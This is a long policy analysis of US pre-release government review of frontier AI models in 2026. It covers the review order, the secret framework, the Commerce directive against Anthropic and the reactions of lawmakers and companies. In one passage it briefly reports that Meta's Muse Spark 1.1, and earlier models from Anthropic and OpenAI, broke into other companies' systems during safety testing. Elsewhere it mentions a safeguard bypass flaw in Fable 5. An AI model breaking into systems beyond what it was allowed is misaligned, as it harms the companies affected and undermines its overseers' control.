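The White House was already considering executive orders on AI by 5 May, when CAISI announced its newest testing agreements (AI Law Wiki, 2026). On 22 May, Politico published a leaked draft of what became the review order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that officials had invited AI executives to a signing before the White House abruptly postponed it. Some of the president's allies in the technology industry had objected. Trump signed the order in private on 2 June, without the usual livestream. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described weeks of conflict inside the White House over how far to regulate.

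*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order, both in the section on frontier models. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before trusted partners received it, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

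Accounts differ on whether the draft's 90-day period was compulsory. The Next Web wrote of "90-day mandatory testing", while BGR described a period of up to 90 days that the draft allowed. BGR's version fits better with an editor's note in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) that calls the signed text nearly identical to the leaked one, because a switch from compulsory to voluntary review would have been a large change. The Next Web may have been describing an earlier draft, but the available evidence suggests that the industry won a shorter window rather than the removal of a mandate.

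### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages

Semafor reported the White House's request in June, and OpenAI complied. Gao (2026) wrote in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the company limited the first release of the GPT-5.6 series to a few trusted partners at the end of June and that officials had to approve access case by case.

The day after OpenAI announced the wide release in July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that he "thought it was a very productive process" and that both sides would learn from this first attempt. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, but Axios wrote that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had each received a nod from the government before wide release.

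These accounts are consistent if officials told OpenAI they had no further objection but issued no decision. That would also have suited the White House legally, because a formal approval would have looked like the preclearance that the review order disclaims. It isn't known what the government's tests found, whether OpenAI changed the model in response, or what officials would have done if the company had gone ahead without them.

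Government records later released in a lawsuit support the account of case-by-case approval. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies, and in October the government had to list what it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the list includes 28 messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy.

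Developers sent officials lists of customers, and officials replied with the names of those that could receive the model. The earliest message was sent five weeks before the framework was finished. Twenty-seven of the messages are emails and one is a letter from the Commerce Department. It may be Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which approved organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos 5. If it is, the government filed an approval under a compulsory licence with approvals under a voluntary scheme and described them all the same way.

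### Gold Eagle

The review order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share the software flaws that AI finds and coordinate fixes. The administration launched it in late July as Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was already operating, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and that open-source software providers were taking part.

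Gold Eagle doesn't review models before release. The law firm K&L Gates explained in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that the program carries out a different section of the order and leaves the frontier model process unchanged. It does give officials another reason to want early access to models, because defenders could use them to find flaws in hospital or bank software before attackers get them. Unlike pre-release review, Gold Eagle also relies on legal protections for companies that share cyber threat information. These come from a 2015 statute and, when Gold Eagle began, were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them.

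### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework for the August deadline. The seven-page document, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is dated 31 July. On 4 August officials went through it with more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not release it to the public. A White House official had told Axios the day before that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

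Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at the meeting, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define those two criteria. It excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the government's 30 days, developers would have to limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would share the review. They encouraged companies to submit near-final models so that the tests would apply to what customers received.

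It is unclear what part the companies played in drafting the framework. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three and Meta had not seen details by the day of the meeting. The first three may have seen a draft but not the final version.

Groups that rarely agree about regulation objected to the secrecy. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies covered, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. Protect Democracy had already requested the text on 7 August and, according to its page *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*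 (2026), sued four agencies on 1 September. The group argued in its complaint that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review.

*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the first release, which came quickly and consisted of 132 pages from the White House science office, nearly all of them redacted. The parties then agreed to narrow the request, but on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including the framework. It withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. This seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the document afterwards or the remark was not about the framework itself. The government identified only one record on the legal authority for the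 framework, a draft of the review order dated 24 May, and withheld that too.

In early November, the framework was still unpublished and no court had ruled on the exemptions. The framework is not known to have been published since. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer who knew the test could train a model to score just under the threshold, and an adversary could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These reasons less clearly justify withholding an entire document about procedure, such as how a company applies and how long it waits.

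### The administration's position by December

The president did not turn these practices into a legislative proposal. In mid-September, while Protect Democracy was pressing for the framework, Trump was denouncing AI regulation on his social media platform, a contrast that Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, mocked. The accord Trump signed with six companies on 29 September was also voluntary. By the end of the autumn, the administration was reviewing models while still opposing regulation in principle. That position is easier to sustain when the review has no statute and no public text.

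Talks with China followed the same pattern. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Nothing announced so far commits either country to test models before release, so the talks have not changed what American developers must do.

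### How Google, Meta and xAI fared

There is no public record of the government restricting a release by Google, Meta or xAI in 2026 as it restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI all had some contact with the review system. Google and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, Google commented on the draft framework, and Google and Meta attended the August meeting. Reports of the meeting do not name xAI as an attendee, but they do not give a full list.

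In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Meta was the third major developer to report such an incident, after Anthropic and OpenAI. No order or request to withdraw a model is known to have followed any of the three companies' incidents, so the lack of known action against Muse Spark is weak evidence of favouritism towards Meta.

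The missing orders may also be misleading, because the 28 messages went to more than one developer and the government withheld the names. Google may have submitted customer lists, as OpenAI did. Even proof that officials left Google alone would not establish unfairness, because its models might have scored below the secret threshold.

The difference between companies that were invited to the August meeting and those that were not is better documented. Uninvited firms could not read the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that details would go only to participants. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this helps the largest companies and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The objection is weaker for those developers because open-weight models are exempt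 from review. It still applies to a small company building a closed model, which might discover late in development that it was expected to set aside a month for government review.

### A request compared with a formal licence

Under the Export Administration Regulations, an applicant for an ordinary export licence gets several things that OpenAI did not have in June, although a licence would formally be a heavier burden.

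| | The request to OpenAI | An ordinary export licence |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A classified threshold; the framework was unfinished | Published lists of controlled items and published policies for reviewing applications |
| Deadline | None for officials; the order's 30 days limit access before the partner stage | Commerce must decide or refer the case to the president within 90 days, with some pauses |
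| Reasons given | None in public | Written notice of an intended denial, with its legal basis |
| Appeal | None under the order | A reply before the denial is final, then an appeal within the department; little access to the courts |
| Equal treatment | Company by company, with names withheld | One rule for everyone who exports the item, though officials decide each application separately |

The Commerce directive fell well short of the licensing process described in the regulations. Lutnick's letter reached one company without warning, and negotiation ended the matter before any ordinary licensing decision became public. A fair comparison is therefore between a request and a licence under published rules. Nobody in the United States has needed such a licence to release a model to the public.

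A person Axios interviewed in July said that industry and government had no shared view of how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards had to be to warrant intervention, and that a standard for this might have avoided the export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI was negotiating in the same weeks without such a standard. A company in that position can't tell whether it has done enough, so it has reason to offer more than officials would have required.

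A request has advantages for both sides. OpenAI could negotiate with people who had the authority to settle the matter, and it released its model widely within weeks, whereas an export licence can take 90 days. It was also free to refuse, at least formally.

### Whether "voluntary" review works as a licence

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the same point to Yicai. She described a system of soft compliance in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. The administration disagrees and says the order's provisions are voluntary. It can point to the order's disclaimer of any licensing power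 and to its own statement that it did not approve GPT-5.6.

The evidence that officials acted as licensors is strongest for the partner stage. When a company submits the names of customers and may serve only those whom officials clear, the officials are doing what a licensing office does, whatever they call it. The government's own description of its emails strongly supports this. The administration's statement about GPT-5.6 does not contradict it, because it concerned the decision to release the model widely, not the earlier choice of partners.

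The case is weaker for the public release. OpenAI and officials negotiated beforehand, and Axios described the government as signaling approval, but no document shows that the company needed it. The system also does not cover every capable model, whereas a general licensing law presumably would. For example, a developer can publish an open-weight model without submitting anything.

Whether voluntary review amounts to a licence also depends on what happens to developers who skip it, and that has not been clearly tested. No developer is known to have refused review of a covered model and released it anyway. The closest case is Anthropic's. By the government's account, which the company disputes, Anthropic declined to fix or withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, and a compulsory order followed within hours or days. But Fable 5 was already on the market, and officials were responding to a particular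 flaw, not to a refusal to take part in testing. Kessler later warned that his bureau could limit models whose makers stayed outside the voluntary process. His warning is more direct evidence, because he would draft the next letter.

For closed models above the threshold, review in the summer of 2026 was in effect a licence to supply early customers, and probably close to one for public release. Developers complied mainly because the Commerce directive had shown them what might happen if they refused. If a later president stopped issuing such directives, companies might be less willing to wait for review, even with the review order still in place. A president who wanted stricter control would inherit a seven-page framework, a classified benchmark and developers already used to submitting their customer lists.

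## How elected officials and party figures responded

Members of Congress knew little more than the public about why the Commerce directive took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. Politico interviewed about a dozen of them the following week for *White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate*, and several said they were shocked and had received no formal briefing. They had to take a position on a new use of government power without seeing the evidence for it.

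Elected officials and party figures addressed three questions: whether the government should be able to stop a release, whether this use of the power was justified, and who should hold that power. Few answered all three. Reporters sought comment mainly from members of the committees that handle technology and security. Those members know more about AI than most of their colleagues and want their committees to keep control of the subject, so their remarks are a poor guide to how the full House or Senate would vote.

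### Republicans on the June directive

Trump's own officials and advisers gave the firmest support. On 13 June Hegseth wrote on X that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. He was defending his own March decision and gave no separate reason for restricting Fable 5.

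Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser but still co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, defended the directive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he claimed that the administration acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the flaw, and that it wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed it. A person briefed on Amodei's calls told the Times that the company had been happy to discuss the concerns. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official said that Anthropic's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust in the company.

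Three weeks earlier, Sacks had helped persuade Trump to postpone the review order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Politico report that Sacks feared voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. In June he defended an actual licence requirement. He could reconcile the two positions by saying that the directive addressed one demonstrated flaw and would end once that flaw was fixed, whereas the review order set up a permanent process. But his concern in May was partly about what a future administration would do with that process.

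Republicans in Congress were more careful. Andrew Garbarino of New York, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat AI's cyber capabilities as a national security issue. He added that the response should not disadvantage American companies, allies or the people who defend critical infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* (2026). The directive had disadvantaged all three, since it cut off allied countries along with hostile ones and led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 for the defenders in Project Glasswing. Garbarino supported the directive's purpose but implicitly objected to most of its effects.

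Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity, told CyberScoop that he would "withhold judgment" until someone had briefed him. Ted Cruz of Texas, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said he had seen only press reports. Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, offered no comment. Waiting was reasonable, since the order was only four days old and the government had not shared its technical basis. It also let all three avoid either criticising a Republican president or endorsing a licence for software.

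Two other Republican senators used the episode to argue for oversight in general, without saying whether the directive itself was right. John Curtis of Utah told Politico that "everybody's realizing you need some type of government oversight", though he said lawmakers were still struggling over what form it should take. Todd Young of Indiana said the public should not have to trust private companies' judgment about a potentially catastrophic risk. He thought the events might "conceivably" bring lawmakers together on a system for reviewing new models.

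None of the Republicans whom the two outlets quoted called the directive unlawful or asked Lutnick to withdraw it. Republican Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina had been blunter in February, when Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. "Why in the hell are we having this discussion in public?" he asked in Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). Tillis was not running for another term, so criticising the administration could carry less political risk for him than for a colleague who faced Republican primary voters. Axios reported that Democratic senators and at least one Republican were urging the Pentagon to withdraw the ultimatum.

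### Bannon, Hawley and the populist case for review

Some of Trump's supporters wanted more government control over AI releases than he did. In May, Steve Bannon, his former adviser, and more than 60 other loyalists asked him in an open letter to test and approve powerful models before their release. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?*, Bannon's faction urged Trump not to allow "unelected elites to experiment on the public without safeguards or accountability". Their proposal left the power with the president and went further than both the voluntary review order and the Commerce directive, which applied to one company.

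Trump's staff were also divided that month. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Kahn reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri shares Bannon's suspicion of the AI companies but wants a law. Hours after Trump signed the review order, Hawley gave a speech attacking the industry and asked his party to act against AI's threat to jobs. He was careful not to criticise the president, according to a report from The Dispatch excerpted by American Compass, the think tank that hosted him. In September he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill for federal testing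 of advanced AI. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in the letter, which Solender (2026) described in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Hawley told reporters it was good that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, but he wanted "a little more process around it" so that it would continue, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He thus praised Trump's practice while asking for a statute that would bind Trump and his successors.

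### Thune, Trump and the role of Congress

In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, responded on 14 September that "Congress has a job to do". He said that guardrails on frontier models made sense to him, but that he wanted a light touch and thought some people were always describing the worst case. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports both his remarks and a post from the same day in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

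Trump also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and he opposed new restrictions from Congress. But his post said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", Roll Call reported. He and Thune therefore disagreed mainly over who should hold the power. Thune was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill that would put frontier developers under federal oversight, while Trump wanted to keep the decision for himself.

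Thune did not present this as a challenge to Trump. Kight and colleagues found that Republicans were only suggesting that Congress had a part in leading on AI, not questioning Trump's ability to do so. Thune can decide what the Senate debates, but *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) pointed out that any serious regulation would still have to survive Trump's veto.

Other Republicans took positions between theirs or outside that argument. Mike Johnson of Louisiana, the House speaker, said AI companies could regulate themselves and could slow down if they wished, but also that Congress "may need to do something". Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then put into law. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in the swing state of Michigan, said Amodei's latest warning had convinced him that "we must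 slow down development". His statement shows that a Republican candidate could support a slowdown while remaining close to Trump.

### Democrats on the power and its holder

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed Trump's review order the day it was signed. In *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), he praised testing before release, as he had when Biden's order proposed it. He also supported giving the NSA the lead role, which his committee had written into three annual intelligence bills. But he was concerned that officials might use the testing partnerships to press companies to change their products or terms of service for partisan ends.

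At that point Warner was praising a voluntary system. Two weeks later, after the Commerce directive, he asked Politico why the government was letting companies release models without testing if even this administration saw a security risk. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, went further, saying that the directive showed how important mandatory reviews were for national security and that he would "certainly support" a bill requiring them.

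Other Democrats criticized how the administration had made its decision. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on Garbarino's committee, complained to CyberScoop of an "ad hoc approach" in which political appointees made the decisions and companies had to guess how to comply. He wanted experts to decide under set standards. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii accused the administration of "picking winners and losers", a practice Wiles had disavowed in May. Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, said the administration's known dislike of Anthropic made him "a little skeptical", but he allowed that the order might have a sound basis.

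ARLnow asked Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, whether the restriction was justified and proportionate (*Beyer calls Trump administration’s approach to AI ‘haphazard’ after advanced models pulled*, 2026). Beyer criticised the administration's handling of AI in general but did not address the order's specifics. Like Rounds and Cruz, who had declined to comment, he avoided a verdict.

Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts responded to the directive by asking why, if Trump thought Anthropic needed export controls, he didn't restrict the chips that would let China build its own version. Chris McGuire, a Biden-era technology official, likewise told the Times that the administration's policy allowed AI chips to go to China. The comparison is a fair challenge to Lutnick's stated concern about foreign military intelligence, but it doesn't establish whether the government should be able to stop an American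 release.

Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wrote that such decisions "shouldn’t turn on a single directive issued at 5 pm on a Friday" and should follow clear rules "built to last beyond any one administration". Even so, her bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, did not make review mandatory. In September she said the bill would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, instead of burying it in the national security agencies. Warner wanted the NSA to lead, so Democrats who agreed on testing still disagreed about which agency should run it.

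By then Democrats held a wider range of positions. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the House Democratic leader, called for slowing development. Ted Lieu of California, with a Republican colleague, promoted a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. Basu concluded that Democrats shared a sense of urgency but had not agreed on a plan.

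According to Politico, some Democrats were wary of legislating on AI while Republicans controlled Washington and expected better terms if they won the House in the November midterms. So Democrats who called for a statute in June were not necessarily ready to vote for one that summer.

### The House letter of 18 June

Two California Democrats, Lieu and Sam Liccardo, and two Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Obernolte, gave the most detailed response in a letter to Lutnick six days after the directive. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Liccardo's office, describes the letter as a request for openness about an action that could set a major precedent.

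The letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published in full, contained twelve questions for the department. Besides the legal authority, the members asked about the factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use and who had carried out the technical evaluations. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked when officials first raised concerns with Anthropic, and whether officials had asked the company to pause or repair the model before ordering it to. Sacks and Anthropic gave conflicting answers to that last question.

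The members asked what criteria and timetable would govern a licence or the end of the restriction, whether other developers had received or would receive such letters, and whether a general control would go through public rulemaking. They also had to ask which official would decide whether to restore access, which shows how little of the process they could see.

The signers set a deadline of 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Kessler answered their question about interagency review in testimony three weeks later, S&P Global reported. The signers took no position on whether the directive was right, which probably made it easier for Republicans to sign. They agreed on the minimum that an administration should explain when it stops a release.

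### Sixteen speakers on three questions

A dash means that the speaker took no clear position in the statements described above.

| Speaker | Party or role | Date in 2026 | Should government be able to stop a release? | Was the directive justified? | Who should hold the power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pete Hegseth | Republican | 13 June | Implied yes | Implied yes | — |
| David Sacks | Trump adviser | 13 June | Yes, until the developer fixes a serious flaw | Yes | The administration, in this case |
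| Andrew Garbarino | Republican | 16 June | — | Right concern, worrying side effects | — |
| Mike Rounds | Republican | 16 June | — | Withheld judgment | — |
| Ted Cruz | Republican | 15 June | — | No verdict before a briefing | — |
| John Curtis | Republican | 16 June | Some oversight, form undecided | — | — |
| Todd Young | Republican | June | Open to a review system | Wanted answers first | Congress, by legislation |
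| John Thune | Republican | 14 September | Guardrails, with a light touch | — | Congress |
| Josh Hawley | Republican | 15 September | Wants federal testing guaranteed | — | Energy Department, under a statute |
| Steve Bannon | Trump ally | May | Yes, by approval before release | Spoke before it | The president |
| Mark Warner | Democrat | 2 and 16 June | Wants testing before release | Pointed to the feud with Anthropic | NSA to lead testing |
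| Josh Gottheimer | Democrat | June | Supports mandatory review | — | Congress, by legislation |
| Bennie Thompson | Democrat | 16 June | Accepts rules based on evidence | No, ad hoc and political | Experts, under set standards |
| Brian Schatz | Democrat | June | — | No, it picked winners and losers | — |
| Elizabeth Warren | Democrat | 16 June | — | Inconsistent with chip exports | — |
| Lori Trahan | Democrat | June and September | Wants rules, without mandatory review | Objected to the method | Commerce Department, under a statute |

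Sacks, Warner, Thompson and Trahan took at least a partial position on all three questions, but no Republican member of Congress in the table did. The gaps may reflect what reporters asked as well as what politicians preferred not to say.

### Reactions to Biden's order in 2023 and 2024

Biden's order required developers to report safety test results but gave officials no power to stop a release. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the Republican who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, nevertheless said it "moves us into a permission based approval process". A Commerce Department official replied that it was "an information gathering exercise", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023).

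Rounds objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act as the legal basis for his AI order. He said that he did not question Biden's intentions but that "we'd like to do this with legislation". A month later, in a Politico article excerpted in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), he said there was "not a national emergency" on AI.

In March 2024 Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired a House subcommittee on technology, called the order "executive overreach and quite frankly illegal" (The Washington Times, 2024). In her prepared remarks, she quoted twenty state attorneys general who argued that the act lets the government promote production but not "gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies" (House Oversight Committee, *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). She also warned that the new presidential powers had no natural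 end because AI would not go away.

Cruz disputed the reasoning behind such measures. His July 2024 statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, called the existential dangers "all theoretical" and accused large companies of exaggerating them to win rules that would shut out competitors. The same day, he tried to attach a repeal of Biden's order to another bill. The committee rejected his amendment 14–12 on party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). The 2024 Republican platform promised to cancel the order.

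Democrats mostly praised Biden's executive order on AI. Sen. Cory Booker's office commended Biden in a statement, and Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington applauded his "swift response". Cantwell also said that Congress had to pass a permanent framework (Vote Smart, *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI*, 2023). Gerry Connolly of Virginia defended Biden's decision to act alone, arguing at Mace's hearing that the president had an obligation to step in because Congress was not serious and was doing nothing. The same argument would have supported Trump acting alone in 2026, but the Democrats who spoke about the Commerce directive did not use it.

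Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in its *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden's sweeping unilateral order had politicised the issue and derailed growing bipartisan momentum for a law.

### Who kept the same position

Warner has been the most clearly consistent, explicitly backing testing before release under both presidents. Under Biden, Cantwell wanted a permanent law, and in September 2026 she called for strong federal standards and independent testing. Young has also been fairly consistent. In 2024 he sponsored a bill with Cantwell to authorise the AI Safety Institute, and he was the only Republican on the committee to vote against a second Cruz amendment, which would have required Congress to approve international AI agreements.

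Rounds is harder to classify. He wanted legislation in 2023, and nothing he said in June 2026 contradicts that. But he said AI was not an emergency when Biden asked for test results, and he withheld judgment when Trump's Commerce Department imposed a licence. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because his published objections to Biden's order came more than a month after its signing, while the Commerce directive lasted only 18 days.

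Cruz changed his position more. Under Biden, he listed "licensing regimes" among the extreme proposals he blamed on doomsday talk, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*. When the government demanded a licence in June 2026, he said only that he hadn't been briefed. By September he was working with Thune on the bill to oversee frontier developers. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have expected the bill to pass and wanted to keep its requirements to a minimum.

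Trump changed position most clearly, revoking Biden's order and then signing one that restored part of its purpose. Warner said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Trump's order is voluntary, unlike Biden's reporting requirement, but the Commerce directive his administration issued ten days later makes it hard for him to argue that he never accepted compulsory measures.

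### Principle or trust

Republicans did not object more strongly to the directive than to Biden's reporting duty, as they should have if the parties disagreed mainly about the principle of review, because the directive was far more coercive. Republicans in Congress who had denounced a duty to share test results, or whose colleagues had, responded to a worldwide licence requirement with questions, caution or partial approval. Their reaction fits better with the view that the parties disagree mainly about who holds the power, as does Sacks's fear of what a later administration would do with voluntary vetting.

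Trust in the president only partly explains the Democrats' positions. Warner welcomed the review order and Gottheimer asked for something stronger, even though Trump was running the review. Democrats showed their distrust by demanding published standards, expert decisions and a statute, which would limit Trump's discretion while keeping the government's power to review models. The Democrats who spoke were more united on the principle of review than the Republicans, whose positions ranged from Bannon's support for compulsory approval to Johnson's support for self-regulation.

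Two other changes between 2024 and 2026 could explain the Republican shift. First, the models became more dangerous, so a senator who dismissed theoretical risks in 2024 could reasonably think differently after Mythos. Second, Biden's duty applied to every developer above a threshold, while the directive restricted only Anthropic, which Trump had called "radical left". Some Republicans who tolerated the directive might have objected if Commerce had restricted a model from a company on good terms with the party.

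## How companies and investors responded, in words and money

Companies had more at stake in the June interventions than politicians did. Late that month, after the White House had asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* described a split among people who had all favoured rapid AI development. Some thought the security risk justified limits on access, while others feared that delays would let Chinese companies overtake American ones. A firm's position depended a good deal on what it sold.

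### What release controls cost, and whom they help

A developer of closed models earns its money by selling access, so it loses sales every week that officials hold a model back. It may also lose its lead. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the business software company Box, told Axios that the leading labs keep overtaking one another, and in such a market a rival needs only a month or so to launch something better. The harm depends largely on whether every developer faces the same delay. The Commerce directive gave Anthropic's customers a reason to try its competitors. A general rule would slow all the leading labs, and could even protect them from new companies that can't afford the same testing staff.

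Developers of open-weight models may gain when officials delay closed models, since the voluntary review exempts open-weight ones. The review doesn't cover Chinese developers at all. Axios cited two security evaluations that found Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, and it noted that use of open Chinese models had surged because they cost little. But compulsory review would be hardest on open-weight developers, because officials can't recall an open-weight model after publication and so have good reason to refuse permission in doubtful cases.

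Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to AI developers and also invest in them. A shutdown hurts those investments, but a cloud company can usually sell its customers access to another model during it. In June, Amazon showed how mixed these interests are when it reported the flaw in Fable 5 to the government despite its investment in Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reported that Amazon went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already following Mythos because large American banks planned to use it.

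Release controls affect the chip maker Nvidia only indirectly, because developers need its processors to train and run models whether or not the public has access to the models. Limits on chip exports, by contrast, immediately reduce its sales. Nvidia would therefore benefit if officials came to treat control over models as a substitute for control over chips, a substitution that Elizabeth Warren objected to in June.

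For investors, the main problem is uncertainty about what a developer is worth. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the staged release of GPT-5.6 "hugely bearish" in a message to Axios, since a lab that needs the government's agreement to release its best product may be worth less. Venture firms also own stakes in many small companies, which would find it harder than OpenAI to pay for a long review.

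Business customers want the newest model, and they want it to still be available next month. A company that officials accept as a trusted partner also gets a head start on competitors that have to wait. Several executives Axios interviewed nevertheless welcomed some government role. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, called it "super important" so long as officials balanced safety against broad access. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, wanted some form of regulation to "keep the companies honest". Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear rules but said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". They complained mostly about unpredictability, which officials could reduce by publishing a rule instead of making private requests.

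### What the developers asked for

On 5 June, three days after Trump signed the review order, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI would comply. The promise required little at first, because the agencies had not yet written the framework. It became more demanding at the end of the month, when OpenAI had to restrict GPT-5.6 to customers whom officials had cleared.

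Anthropic asked for much more. On 10 June Amodei published an essay calling for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and AI that speeds up these other dangers by automating AI research. Axios reports that Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a deployment if the tests found an unacceptable risk. Anthropic received the Commerce directive two days later and obeyed it, but objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

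The shutdown did not change the company's position. In its 21 July statement, *Anthropic is donating another $20 million to Public First Action*, Anthropic (2026) argued that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should be able to "slow or block" models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also asked for civil penalties and tighter export controls on advanced chips. Its support for export controls puts it in direct conflict with Nvidia.

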